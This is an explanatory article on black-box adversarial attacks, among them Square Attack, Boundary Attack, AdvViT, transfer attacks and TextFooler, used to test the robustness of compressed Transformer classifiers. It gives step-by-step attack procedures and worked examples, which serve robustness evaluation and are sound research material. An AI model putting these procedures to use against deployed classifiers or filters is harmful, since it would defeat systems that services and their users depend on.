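# Black-box adversarial attacks as a test of robustness in compressed Transformers

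## What does it mean to test a compressed Transformer by attacking it from outside?

The Transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models and many image classifiers. Large ones are expensive to run. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters and takes up about 350 gigabytes in 16-bit form (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Transformer Compression*). Engineers therefore compress such models before putting them on a phone or a busy server, and they usually judge the result by its accuracy on ordinary test data. That accuracy doesn't show how the compressed model behaves on inputs deliberately altered to make it fail, so researchers attack the model with such inputs. A black-box attack does this from outside, without access to the model's weights.

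It is hard to predict whether compression will make a model easier or harder to fool. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed experiments on mostly convolutional networks, an older design for images, and found contradictory results. Plain quantization lowered robustness in one study and raised it in another, and the results for pruning were similarly mixed. Differences in testing may explain some of the disagreement, since the two studies that found a benefit from pruning reported no results for projected gradient descent, a standard strong attack.

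### The model, and what compression changes in it

A Transformer first cuts its input into tokens (words or word pieces in a text, small square patches in an image) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector, compares queries with keys, and uses the result to take weighted averages of the values:

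$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here *d* is the length of the vectors. Several of these computations, called heads, run in parallel. A feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. BERT-base, the smaller version of a text model that Google released in 2018, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and vectors of 768 numbers. In a classifier, a final layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive scores that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label.

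Pruning deletes parts of the model. The simplest form sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. Saha and Xu (2025), in *Vision Transformers on the Edge*, note that scattered zeros often save no time because they fit badly with how chips fetch memory. Removing whole heads, channels or layers suits the hardware better but tends to reduce accuracy more. Low-rank factorization keeps every layer but replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix holds 589,824 numbers, while a 768 × 64 matrix and a 64 × 768 matrix together hold 98,304.

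Quantization stores numbers more coarsely. With a step size *s*, an offset *z* and *b* bits, a value *x* becomes the integer

$$x_{int} = \text{clamp}\big(\text{round}(x/s) + z,\; 0,\; 2^b-1\big)$$

and the model treats it as *s*(*x*<sub>int</sub> − *z*) from then on. Eight bits give 256 levels and a quarter of the memory of 32-bit numbers. Suppose *s* is 0.02 and *z* is 128. Then 0.537 and 0.545 both become 155, which stands for 0.54, and the difference between them is gone. Post-training quantization picks *s* and *z* for a finished model from a few sample inputs. Quantization-aware training puts the rounding into the training itself, so that the weights can adapt to it. For large language models the post-training kind is now the dominant tool, according to *COMPOT* (2026), and some methods go down to three or four bits.

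Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the scores of a larger teacher, and sometimes its internal values too. Weight sharing uses one set of weights for many layers. Token dropping leaves the core network unchanged and discards or merges tokens that look uninformative, up to a preset ratio, as *Token Compression Meets Compact Vision Transformers* (2025) describes. According to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the computation for *N* tokens and vectors of length *D* grows roughly as *N·D*² + *N*²*·D*. Halving the tokens therefore more than halves the computation.

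*Compressing Large-Scale Transformer-Based Models* (Ganesh, Chen and colleagues, 2020) collects published results for BERT. A selection of them shows how much the compression methods differ in speed and accuracy loss. Small differences mean little, because the speeds were measured on different graphics processors and each paper averaged accuracy loss over its own choice of tasks.

| Method applied to BERT-base | Remaining size | Speed on a graphics processor | Average accuracy loss (points) |
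|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, mixed bit widths | 15% | 1× | 0.6 |
| Weight pruning, 3% of layer weights kept | 23.8% | 1× | 4.73 |
| Structured pruning of depth and width | 39.1% | 2.93× | 1.86 |
| Low-rank factorization | 60.6% | 0.92× | 0.13 |
| Distillation (DistilBERT) | 60.7% | 1.94× | 1.73 |
| Weight sharing (ALBERT) | 10.7% | 1.2× | 0.58 |
| Token dropping, layer by layer | 100% | 2.5× | 1.1 |

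The accuracy column covers only unaltered inputs. A robustness test compares how the original, full-size model and the compressed model perform on inputs altered to cause errors.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

Let *x* be an input with correct label *y*, and let *f* be the classifier. An altered input *x*′ is an adversarial example if

$$D(x,x') \le \epsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f(x') \ne y$$

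where *D* measures the size of the change and ε is the limit. The point of the limit is that the correct answer should stay the same. For images the two usual choices of *D* are the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of all squared changes.

*RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets the L-infinity limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel colour images. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in the image can change at once. The L2 limit is 0.5, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker can change a single value by half its range or change every value equally, by about 2.3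 of the 255 steps. Text can't be changed by such small amounts, so attacks on text models replace characters or words, and testers limit the number of replacements and require that the text keep its meaning.

Limits of this kind are artificial, and real attackers don't have to respect them. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but argue that a model that fails under such narrow limits will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, though passing does not prove that it would withstand them.

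A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, what changes are allowed, and what the attacker knows. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge matters most for compressed models. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how to change each pixel to increase the error. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the model's confidence scores and must find a good direction by trying small changes and observing their effect on the scores. In a decision-based, or hard-label, attack, the attacker sees only the final label and usually needs many more queries.

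A transfer attack can work without any answers from the target. The attacker builds adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, and tries them on the target. This works because different networks often make the same mistakes. The attacker can also train the surrogate. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), the attackers queried an Amazon-hosted classifier of handwritten digits for 800 labels, trained a surrogate on them, and built adversarial images on that surrogate. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of these images. The permitted change was large, 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

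The original model is often public, so an attacker can use it as a surrogate for the compressed one. An attack built this way is black-box in the sense that it does not use the compressed model's own weights, although it would also fit the "gray-box" category that NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses for attackers with partial knowledge. An attack that queries the compressed model or computes its gradients is a direct attack.

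### Counting the damage

Suppose the original model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, and an attacker turns 54 of those 90 into errors, leaving 36 correct. Robust accuracy is the share of all images still labelled correctly, which is 36/100, or 36%. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attacker turned into errors, which is 54/90, or 60%.

Now suppose the compressed model labels 80 of the same 100 images correctly and the attacker breaks 44. Its robust accuracy is again 36%, but the attack success rate falls to 44/80, or 55%, because the compressed model got ten more images wrong before the attack. A paper that reported only the success rate could wrongly conclude that compression had made the model more robust.

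Two further measures describe the attacker's effort. They are the smallest successful perturbation, which is the least distance *D* at which the attacker can change the label, averaged over inputs, and the number of queries the attacker needed. Testers usually set a fixed query budget because real services charge for queries or detect them. An average over only the successful attacks then leaves out the inputs on which the attacker ran out of queries.

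### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack leaves behind an input that anyone can run through the model to confirm the error. A failed attack shows that one search, with one budget and one set of settings, came back empty. The true robust accuracy of a model is the share of inputs that it classifies correctly under *every* permitted change, and no tester can try them all. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard, which in practice means hopeless at scale, even for a network with a single layer. So

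$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy measured under an attack}$$

and every measured figure is an upper bound. Better attacks can only push it down. (Certification methods prove lower bounds, but these often fall far below the truth.) Random noise is a poor substitute for a search: if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing it, by the arithmetic of Carlini and colleagues.

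A case from *RobustBench* shows how loose the bound can be. A standard battery of attacks put one model's robust accuracy at 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then reran one of these attacks, a score-based one, on the same model from 30 random starting points instead of one, and the figure dropped to 7.40%.

The problem is worse for compression research, because the result of interest is the difference between two such upper bounds. If the original model measures 30% and the compressed one 45%, the true values might be 28% and 10%, which would reverse their order. The comparison is meaningful only if there is reason to think that the attack worked about equally well on both models.

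### Why use black-box attacks at all?

The standard advice is to prefer white-box attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model able to withstand an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one with less, but that the reverse does not hold. Testers of compressed models have several reasons to use black-box attacks instead, or at least to use both.

The simplest reason to use a black-box attack is that the gradients may be missing. Rounding changes values in steps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The software that runs 8-bit models with integer arithmetic also often has no code for computing gradients. Parekh, Shukla and Shah (2022), in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers*, could not pass gradients through their quantized models in the PyTorch library, so they used black-box attacks, which they called less effective. Shen, Edalati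 and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, met the same limitation with convolutional networks and ran three attacks on the quantized ones instead of seven. Token dropping interrupts gradients in a similar way, because each token is either kept or dropped, and a tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't affect that choice.

Attackers can sometimes get around this obstacle. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker can run the real model forwards, then replace the step that blocks gradients with a smooth approximation when computing them backwards. For rounding, the approximation can be as crude as treating the step as if it did nothing. But somebody has to build this workaround for each model, whereas a black-box attack runs on the deployed version unchanged.

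The second reason to test with black-box attacks is that they are realistic. NIST calls them the most practical kind of attack because they need only the interface that ordinary users have. This argument is strong for a model behind a web service but weaker for one on a phone, because the attacker may own the phone and be able to copy the weights from it.

The last reason is gradient masking, a property of a model that hides the signal an attack follows but leaves the adversarial examples in place. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, which applied it to defences that leave a model without useful gradients. It can also be accidental, according to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), and Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found it in networks with one-bit weights. It has misled specialists.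 Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference, found that seven relied on it, and broke six of those completely and one partially. A black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking. The white-box attacker has more information and should never do worse, so if it does, the gradients are probably misleading.

The check can reveal gradient masking but can't rule it out. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) describes a noise-injection defence that passed all the usual checks for masking, even though its apparent robustness came from masking. Carlini and colleagues also warn that score-based black-box attacks can fail when a model's outputs are cut off at a threshold, and that randomness in the model defeats many gradient-free methods.

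Black-box attacks are also weaker on average than white-box attacks, so success rates are hard to compare when models face different attacks. Parekh and colleagues tested their pruned models with a white-box method and their quantized ones with rotations, speckle noise and blended noise. They could compare each compressed model with its original under the same attack, but we can't use their success rates to rank quantization against pruning.

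## How do black-box attacks on image Transformers work?

A white-box attacker can use one backward pass through a model to learn how each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image affects the error. A black-box attacker has to find a harmful combination of changes without that information. Researchers developed most black-box methods for convolutional networks, and several are much less effective on Transformers, so a low success rate may reflect a poor choice of attack rather than a robust model.

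### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees the scores first combines them into one number that falls as the model gets closer to a mistake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used

$$L(x) = \log p_y(x) - \max_{k \ne y} \log p_k(x)$$

where *p*<sub>y</sub> is the score of the correct class. Once *L* drops below zero, another class has the highest score. They took logarithms because a well-trained model often gives one class nearly all of its confidence, which makes changes in the other scores hard to see.

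The attacker then raises one colour value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the two results:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here *e*<sub>i</sub> is a change to value *i* alone, and *h* was 0.0001. The estimate takes two queries per colour value. A single full gradient for a 299 × 299 image takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of steps. Chen and colleagues therefore updated 128 values at a time. On large images they also searched for a small pattern of noise, such as 32 × 32 pixels, and enlarged it to cover the whole image.

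*Natural evolution strategies* (NES) avoid the cost per pixel by changing all the values at once in random directions. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) combined this estimator with projected gradient descent. In the notation of *Output Randomization* (2021), the estimate is

$$g = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

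where each *u*<sub>i</sub> is a random direction and σ sets how far the attacker moves along it. A direction that raises *L* enters the sum with a positive weight, and one that lowers it enters with a negative weight. Fifty directions cost 100 queries whatever the size of the image, though the estimate is noisy. The attacker moves every colour value one small step against the sign of *g*, clips the result to the permitted limit, and starts again.

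*Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), an early draft of the same work, explains that NES actually estimates the slope of an average of *L* over random points around *x*. This matters for quantized models. Suppose a model rounds its input with a step of 0.02. ZOO's two queries lie only 0.0002 apart, so about 99 times in 100 they round to the same value, return the same score and give a slope of zero. Otherwise they fall on either side of a rounding threshold, and the estimate is about 100 times too large. Sampling over a distance of several rounding steps removes most of this error. A tester who keeps the default setting could easily mistake the effect of rounding for robustness.

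### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random changes instead of estimating slopes. The attacker tries a change, checks the scores, and keeps the change only if it reduces the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means the model has made an error.

For the L-infinity limit ε, the attack runs as follows:

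1. The attacker covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, every colour channel goes up or down by the full ε, at random.
2. The attacker picks a square at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel, and sets every pixel in the square to its original value plus or minus ε.
3. If the margin falls, the square stays. Otherwise the attacker restores the previous image.
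4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 with squares that shrink on a fixed schedule, and stops at the first error or when the query budget runs out.

In the tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the first squares covered 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 pixels on a 224 × 224 image. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their area halves eight times, and the last squares measure about 3 × 3 pixels.

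In an invented example, a model gives a photograph of a cat a margin of 0.70, and the stripes lower it to 0.45. The first square falls on the background and raises the margin to 0.50, so the attacker discards it. The second covers an ear and lowers the margin to 0.20, so the attacker keeps it. The third overlaps the second and lowers the margin to −0.05. Another class now scores higher than "cat", so the attack has succeeded after five queries, including one each for the original image and the stripes.

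Every accepted change uses the full limit, so the attack doesn't need many small steps. The shape of the change also affects the number of queries. On ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, Andriushchenko and colleagues needed an average of 73 queries with squares and 401 when they changed the same number of scattered pixels with independent signs. On another network, VGG-16, the median was one query, so the initial stripes alone fooled it at least half the time.

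Their explanation for the squares is that a convolutional filter looks at a small square window, and a solid square of changed pixels fills more such windows than any other shape of the same area. A vision Transformer also reads the image in squares, but these lie on a fixed grid, and the attacker's randomly placed squares usually cross the grid lines. The explanation therefore applies only partly to Transformers, and the query counts above may not be typical of them.

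Square Attack does well where gradient masking defeats other methods. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had undergone *adversarial training*, which is training on adversarial examples. The training covered L-infinity changes, but the attacks used L2 changes of up to 2.5. White-box projected gradient descent, restarted 100 times, left a robust accuracy of 36.0%, while Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Three other score-based attacks left 32.4%, 75.8% and 94.9%. An arbitrary black-box attack is therefore a poor check for gradient masking, since two of these four made the model look more robust than the white-box attack did.

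Square Attack still depends on scores that respond to changes in the image. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes defences that exploit this by adding random noise to queries, randomizing the model's internal values, or altering the logits to mislead the attacker. Rounding the scores can have a similar effect by accident. If the rounded score for the correct class is 1.00 on every nearby image, no square lowers the margin, and the attacker rejects them all.

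### Attacks that see only the label

When the target model returns only a label, a small change to a correctly classified image usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns nothing. Decision-based attackers therefore start from an image that the model already misclassifies, often the original plus heavy noise, and move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong. Testers usually report the L2 distance between the final image and the original.

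Boundary Attack, from 2018, is the oldest of these methods. Shi, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-based Black-box Attack Against Vision Transformers via Patch-wise Adversarial Removal*, write its step as

$$x_{new} = x^* + a\,\frac{\eta}{\lVert\eta\rVert} + b\,\frac{x-x^*}{\lVert x-x^*\rVert}$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x*\* is the closest misclassified image so far, and η is random noise. The first added term moves the image in a random direction and the second moves it towards the original. The experiments used *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.003. If the label is still wrong, the new image replaces *x*\*. If the label is correct, the attacker has used a query and learned only that this step fails.

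HopSkipJump estimates a direction before each step. The attacker first tests the image halfway between the misclassified one and the original, then repeats the test on whichever half contains the change of label. Ten such queries locate the decision boundary to within about a thousandth of the starting distance. From that point, the attacker tries many small random changes and records the label for each. The attacker then reverses the changes that restored the correct label and averages them with the ones that produced an error, which gives a direction pointing roughly away from the correct class. The attacker takes a step that way and searches back towards the original, which should lead to a boundary point closer to the original.

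Both methods can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. Randomness in the model can flip labels near the decision boundary and mislead a binary search. Image services often resize or crop an image before classifying it. Djilani and colleagues cite work in which such preprocessing made decision-based attacks about seven times less effective until the attackers accounted for it.

### Adapting the attack to patches

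Shi and colleagues measured how much noise they could remove from each of the 196 patches of a misclassified image before a small vision Transformer recovered the correct label. They could remove all the noise from many patches without correcting the error, but in others almost any reduction restored the correct label. Boundary Attack shrinks the noise at about the same rate in every patch, so the most sensitive patches limit how much noise it can remove from the rest.

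Their alternative, patch-wise adversarial removal, erases noise one block at a time:

1. The attacker adds random noise to the image, doubling its strength until the model makes an error.
2. The attacker divides the image into large blocks, 56 × 56 pixels in the ImageNet tests, and erases the noise in the block that contains the most.
3. If the model still gives a wrong label, the block stays clean. If it recovers, the attacker puts the noise back and marks the block as sensitive.
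4. After trying every block that still has noise, the attacker halves the block size and repeats the process, down to 7 × 7 pixels.

Patch-wise removal took about 247 queries per image on a small vision Transformer with 16 × 16 patches. On that model, the starting noise had a median L2 size of 96.25. HopSkipJump reduced it to 65.81, Boundary Attack to 21.52 and patch-wise removal to 15.10. Shi and colleagues recommend using patch-wise removal to prepare the starting point for another attack, and Boundary Attack reached 11.09 when it started this way. Shi and colleagues report less noise for the same number of queries, but do not report how many queries this saves at equal noise.

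The gain may not come from the Transformer's patches. The same preparation cut Boundary Attack's median on ResNet-101, a convolutional network, from 16.25 to 7.29, a slightly larger relative improvement than on the Transformer. Removing useless noise block by block seems to help on both kinds of model.

*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (Zhou, Shi and Wang, 2024) provides better evidence that patches matter. Its attack, AdvViT, uses a discrete cosine transform to describe each 16 × 16 patch as a mixture of 256 wave patterns, from broad gradual changes to fine detail. The attacker alters only the nine broadest patterns in each colour channel of each patch, which leaves 5,292 numbers to search over instead of 150,528. AdvViT makes larger changes to high-contrast patches, where people are less likely to notice them.

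AdvViT chooses a direction in this smaller space using an earlier decision-based method called Sign-OPT. A binary search finds how far the attacker must go in the current direction before the label changes. The attacker then tilts the direction slightly and checks the label at the same distance. If the label is wrong, the boundary is nearer in the tilted direction, so each tilt needs only one query. The attacker averages the results to choose the next direction.

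Zhou and colleagues ran AdvViT+, an improved version of AdvViT, on 100 images and counted an attack as successful when the L2 change to the image was at most 5.0. DeiT and Swin are two families of vision Transformer.

| Target | Sign-OPT | Sign-OPT+ (the method AdvViT+ builds on) | AdvViT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 67% | 67% | 58% |
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 85% | 82% | 75% |
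| DeiT-Small | 11% | 45% | 72% |
| DeiT-Base | 21% | 46% | 60% |
| Swin-Tiny | 22% | 53% | 70% |
| Swin-Small | 16% | 34% | 34% |

The changes improved the attack on most of the Transformers and weakened it on both convolutional networks, as one would expect if the patches were responsible. On the smallest DeiT model, blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, which match the model's patches, needed an average L2 change of 3.18, compared with 3.65 for 8 × 8 blocks and 3.70 for 20 × 20 blocks. These results, like those of Shi and colleagues, show lower distortion at an equal query budget rather than a number of queries saved.

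The choice of attack also changes which model looks more robust. Sign-OPT attacks succeed 11% of the time on DeiT-Small and 67% on ResNet-50, so DeiT-Small looks far more robust. With AdvViT+, the rates are 72% on DeiT-Small and 58% on ResNet-50, so DeiT-Small looks less robust. With only 100 images, small differences in the table mean little, but this reversal is too large to be chance. A comparison between an original model and a compressed one could mislead in the same way if compression makes the chosen attack less suited to the model.

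Attackers can also limit the number of pixels they change instead of the size of the changes. In *Query Efficient Decision Based Sparse Attacks Against Black-Box Deep Learning Models*, Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2022) search for a small set of pixels to copy into the image from a second picture. They start with several candidate sets, combine and alter them at random, and replace the worst set whenever a new one does better. In one example, copying 78 of 50,176 pixels was enough to make the model classify a traffic light as a street sign.

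### Building the attack on another model

The main risk in a transfer attack is overfitting to the surrogate. Many small steps along the surrogate's gradients can produce an image that exploits a quirk of the surrogate but does not fool the target. Most improvements to these attacks try to prevent this.

One remedy is momentum. The attacker keeps a running total of past gradients, so that a single odd gradient can't change the direction by much:

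$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_t,y)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_t,y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = \text{clip}\big(x_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

*J* is the surrogate's error, which the attacker wants to increase; μ sets how much of the past total carries over; and α is the step size. Djilani and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 within a limit of 4/255, with μ set to 1. Another remedy is input diversity. The attacker randomly resizes and pads the image before computing some of the gradients, so the changes must work on several versions of it. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, momentum alone succeeded on 57.77% of images, and the attack with input diversity succeeded on 71.31%.

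An attacker can also use many surrogates. LGV continues to train a surrogate at a high learning rate and saves 40 versions along the way. It reached 90.11% on the same target. BASES, a hybrid method, combines ten different surrogates and adjusts the weight of each based on the target's responses to about 20 queries. It reached 81.08%. TREMBA, another hybrid, trains a network on surrogates to generate harmful patterns, then searches over the few numbers that control that network. It reached 89.56% with about 4,000 queries.

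### What RobustBlack found

These success rates come from *RobustBlack*, in which Djilani and colleagues asked whether modern black-box attacks still work on models with published defences. They ran 13 attacks in the first experiment, nine of them transfer attacks and four that query the target, on 5,000 ImageNet images with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. They began with an ordinary and an adversarially trained ResNet-50, then went on to nine defended models, including several Transformers. (Their abstract counts eight defences.)

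Adversarial training stopped nearly all the attacks. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, TREMBA's success rate fell from 89.56% to 3.56%, and BASES's fell from 81.08% to 2.83%. Four times the computation hardly helped either attack. Square Attack had the highest success rate, at about 16%. Djilani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training is an effective baseline defence for systems that people access through an interface.

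That may be true of the attacks they ran, but AutoAttack, a standard battery of mostly white-box attacks, still fooled the same ResNet-50 on 43.84% of images. On Swin-L, a large defended Transformer, AutoAttack succeeded on 25.98% of images and Square Attack on 8.65%. No transfer attack with an ordinary surrogate succeeded on more than about 1.3%, so a tester who ran only those attacks would have concluded that Swin-L was almost impossible to fool. Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries per image, a tenth of the number its inventors used on ImageNet, so a longer run might have found more errors.

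Much of the transfer attacks' weakness came from the surrogate. When Djilani and colleagues replaced the ordinary surrogates with adversarially trained ones, the success rate of BASES rose from 1.26% to 12.55% on Swin-L, and the average gain across attacks and defended targets was about six percentage points. Against the ordinary ResNet-50, the same change cut BASES's success rate from 81.08% to 17.94%. They also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that defended models' gradients resemble each other more than they resemble those of ordinary models, even across very different architectures. According to Djilani and colleagues, *BlackboxBench*, a 2025 benchmark that implements 59 black-box attacks, also found that attacks work better when the surrogate is trained like the target.

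One defended model, which combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, was the most robust of nine against AutoAttack but the least robust against BASES with ordinary surrogates. AutoAttack succeeded on it 25.48% of the time, and BASES 4.77%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the model's ordinary network shares its weaknesses with the surrogates. A transfer attack therefore measures similarity to the surrogate as well as robustness, which is a problem when the surrogate is the original version of a compressed model.

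### Noise, rotation and translation

The simplest attacks add random noise at increasing strengths, rotate the image through a series of angles, or shift it by a few pixels, and stop when the label changes. They don't use the result of one attempt to improve the next. They are quick to run and resemble what a camera might produce, but they are weak because they explore so little. A rotation has one adjustable number and a shift has two, while a direct search can change every colour value separately. Rotations and shifts also usually exceed the L-infinity and L2 limits, so their success rates can't be compared directly with those of the other attacks.

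The attacks in Shi and colleagues' experiments start with plain random noise. On the small vision Transformer described above, the noise that first caused an error had a median L2 size of 96.25. Patch-wise removal and a further decision-based attack reduced this to 6.19, about one fifteenth as much. A model that withstands random noise of a given size may therefore still fail under a much smaller change that an attacker has searched for.

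The table below compares the families. The query costs are those of the experiments above, and most would rise on a model with defences.

| Family | What the attacker sees | Typical query cost | What can blind it | What its failure does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation (ZOO, NES) | Confidence scores | Two per colour value or random direction, at every step | Rounding, scores stuck near 0 or 1, added noise | That sampling over a larger distance would also fail |
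| Square Attack | Confidence scores | Averages of 31 to 197 on undefended convolutional networks; budgets of 1,000 to 10,000 | Scores that don't move, altered scores, randomness | That a white-box attack or a larger budget would fail |
| Decision-based (Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, patch methods) | The label | About 250 for patch-wise removal; budgets of 1,000 to 4,000 for full attacks | Randomness near the boundary, unnoticed resizing, a search unsuited to patches | That no smaller harmful change exists |
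| Transfer | Nothing until the final test; some answers in hybrid methods | None to build the attack; about 20 to 4,000 for hybrids | A surrogate unlike the target | That a direct attack on the target would fail |
| Noise, rotation, translation | The label | One per strength, angle or shift | Too few adjustable numbers to reach most adversarial examples | That the model withstands any deliberate search |

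## How do black-box attacks on text Transformers work?

Text is made of discrete words, so a reader can see any change to it. An attacker could compute a tiny change to a word's vector inside the model, but the resulting vector usually matches no real word, as Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*.

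This leaves the attacker to search over combinations of words. If each word in a 20-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, the sentence has 6<sup>20</sup> versions, or about 3.7 quadrillion. A text attack therefore needs rules that limit the substitutes to plausible ones and a search method that finds a combination that fools the model in few queries. Looser rules and a better search both raise the success rate, which makes attacks hard to compare.

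### TextFooler, step by step

TextFooler is a score-based attack by Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It works as follows:

1. The attacker deletes each word in turn and records how far the score of the correct label falls. For word *i* of text *X* with correct label *y*, the importance is

$$I_i = F_y(X) - F_y(X \text{ without word } i)$$

   If the deletion changes the label, the attacker adds the rise in the new label's score.

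2. The attacker ranks the words by importance and drops stop words such as "the" and "when".
3. For the top word, the attacker collects up to 50 near-synonyms. These are its closest neighbours in a set of word vectors built to keep synonyms together and antonyms apart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.)
4. The attacker discards candidates with a different part of speech. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, then turns the old and new sentences into vectors, and the attacker discards candidates that move the sentence too far.
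5. The attacker tries the remaining candidates on the target. If any of them changes the label, the attacker picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar and stops. Otherwise the attacker keeps the swap that lowers the correct label's score most and goes on to the next word.

In an invented example, a classifier gives "A funny and touching film about two brothers" a score of 0.94 for "positive". The deletions that matter give these scores:

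| Deleted word | Score for "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| touching | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| funny | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| film | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| brothers | 0.93 | 0.01 |

The attacker starts with "touching". The part-of-speech filter removes "touch", and the sentence filter removes "tactile". Of the two candidates left, "moving" gives 0.90 and "emotive" gives 0.66, so the attacker keeps "emotive". For "funny", the attacker tries "amusing" (0.58), "comical" (0.53) and "laughable" (0.34). With two classes, a score below 0.5 means the label has changed, so the attack has succeeded. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, eight for the deletions and five for the candidates. The result is "A laughable and emotive film about two brothers", which a person might also call negative.

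Jin and colleagues attacked BERT-base on several tasks. On MR, a collection of one-sentence film reviews, the model's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. The attack changed 16.7% of the words and took 166 queries on average. On SNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 4.0% in about 60 queries. On IMDB, where film reviews average 215 words, the attack took 1,134 queries but changed only 6.1% of the words.

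### Where the attack can go blind

The attacker ranks words and chooses between swaps using differences in the correct label's score. Suppose the invented classifier's logits are all multiplied by 100. Every label stays the same, because the largest logit remains the largest. But the scores after the four deletions are now so close to 1 that a computer using 32-bit numbers stores each as exactly 1. All four words then have an importance of zero, and "moving" and "emotive" look equally useless. The attacker can still see when the label changes, but can't tell which edits bring the text closer to a changed label.

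*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan et al., 2024) showed that this kind of rescaling alone raised a Transformer's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 17.8% to 54.4%.

Jin and colleagues measured how much the ranking contributes by changing words in BERT's inputs in random order. BERT's accuracy under attack was then 68.3% on MR, compared with 11.5% when the attack used the ranking. On AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, it was 80.8% compared with 12.5%. They held the share of changed words fixed, so the attacker could not make up for a bad order by changing more words. Without that limit, a random order would probably weaken the attack less.

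### PWWS and particle swarm optimization

PWWS, the attack of Ren and colleagues, uses the scores more thoroughly before it changes anything. The attacker replaces each word with an "unknown" marker and records the drop in the correct label's score, which is the word's saliency *S<sub>i</sub>*. The attacker also tries every synonym of every word and notes the largest drop that any of them causes, Δ*P<sub>i</sub>*. The words then go in order of

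$$H_i = \text{softmax}(S)_i \cdot \Delta P_i$$

so a word comes early if the model depends on it and it also has a damaging synonym. TextFooler's ranking covers only the first of these. On a convolutional network for IMDB reviews, ordering by saliency alone meant replacing 14.38% of the words, and the combined score cut this to 3.81%. PWWS has the same weakness as TextFooler. If the scores barely move, every saliency is near zero, the softmax gives all words the same weight, and the Δ*P<sub>i</sub>* are near zero as well.

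The substitutes come from WordNet, a database of synonyms. Names and numbers have no synonyms, so the attacker replaces them with the most frequent item of the same type that never occurs in training texts of the correct class. The replacement therefore tends to be associated with the wrong class. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a reviewer who hated a film "gave this movie 1/10", and the attack changed "1/10" to "7". The model changed its classification to positive, which counted as a successful attack.

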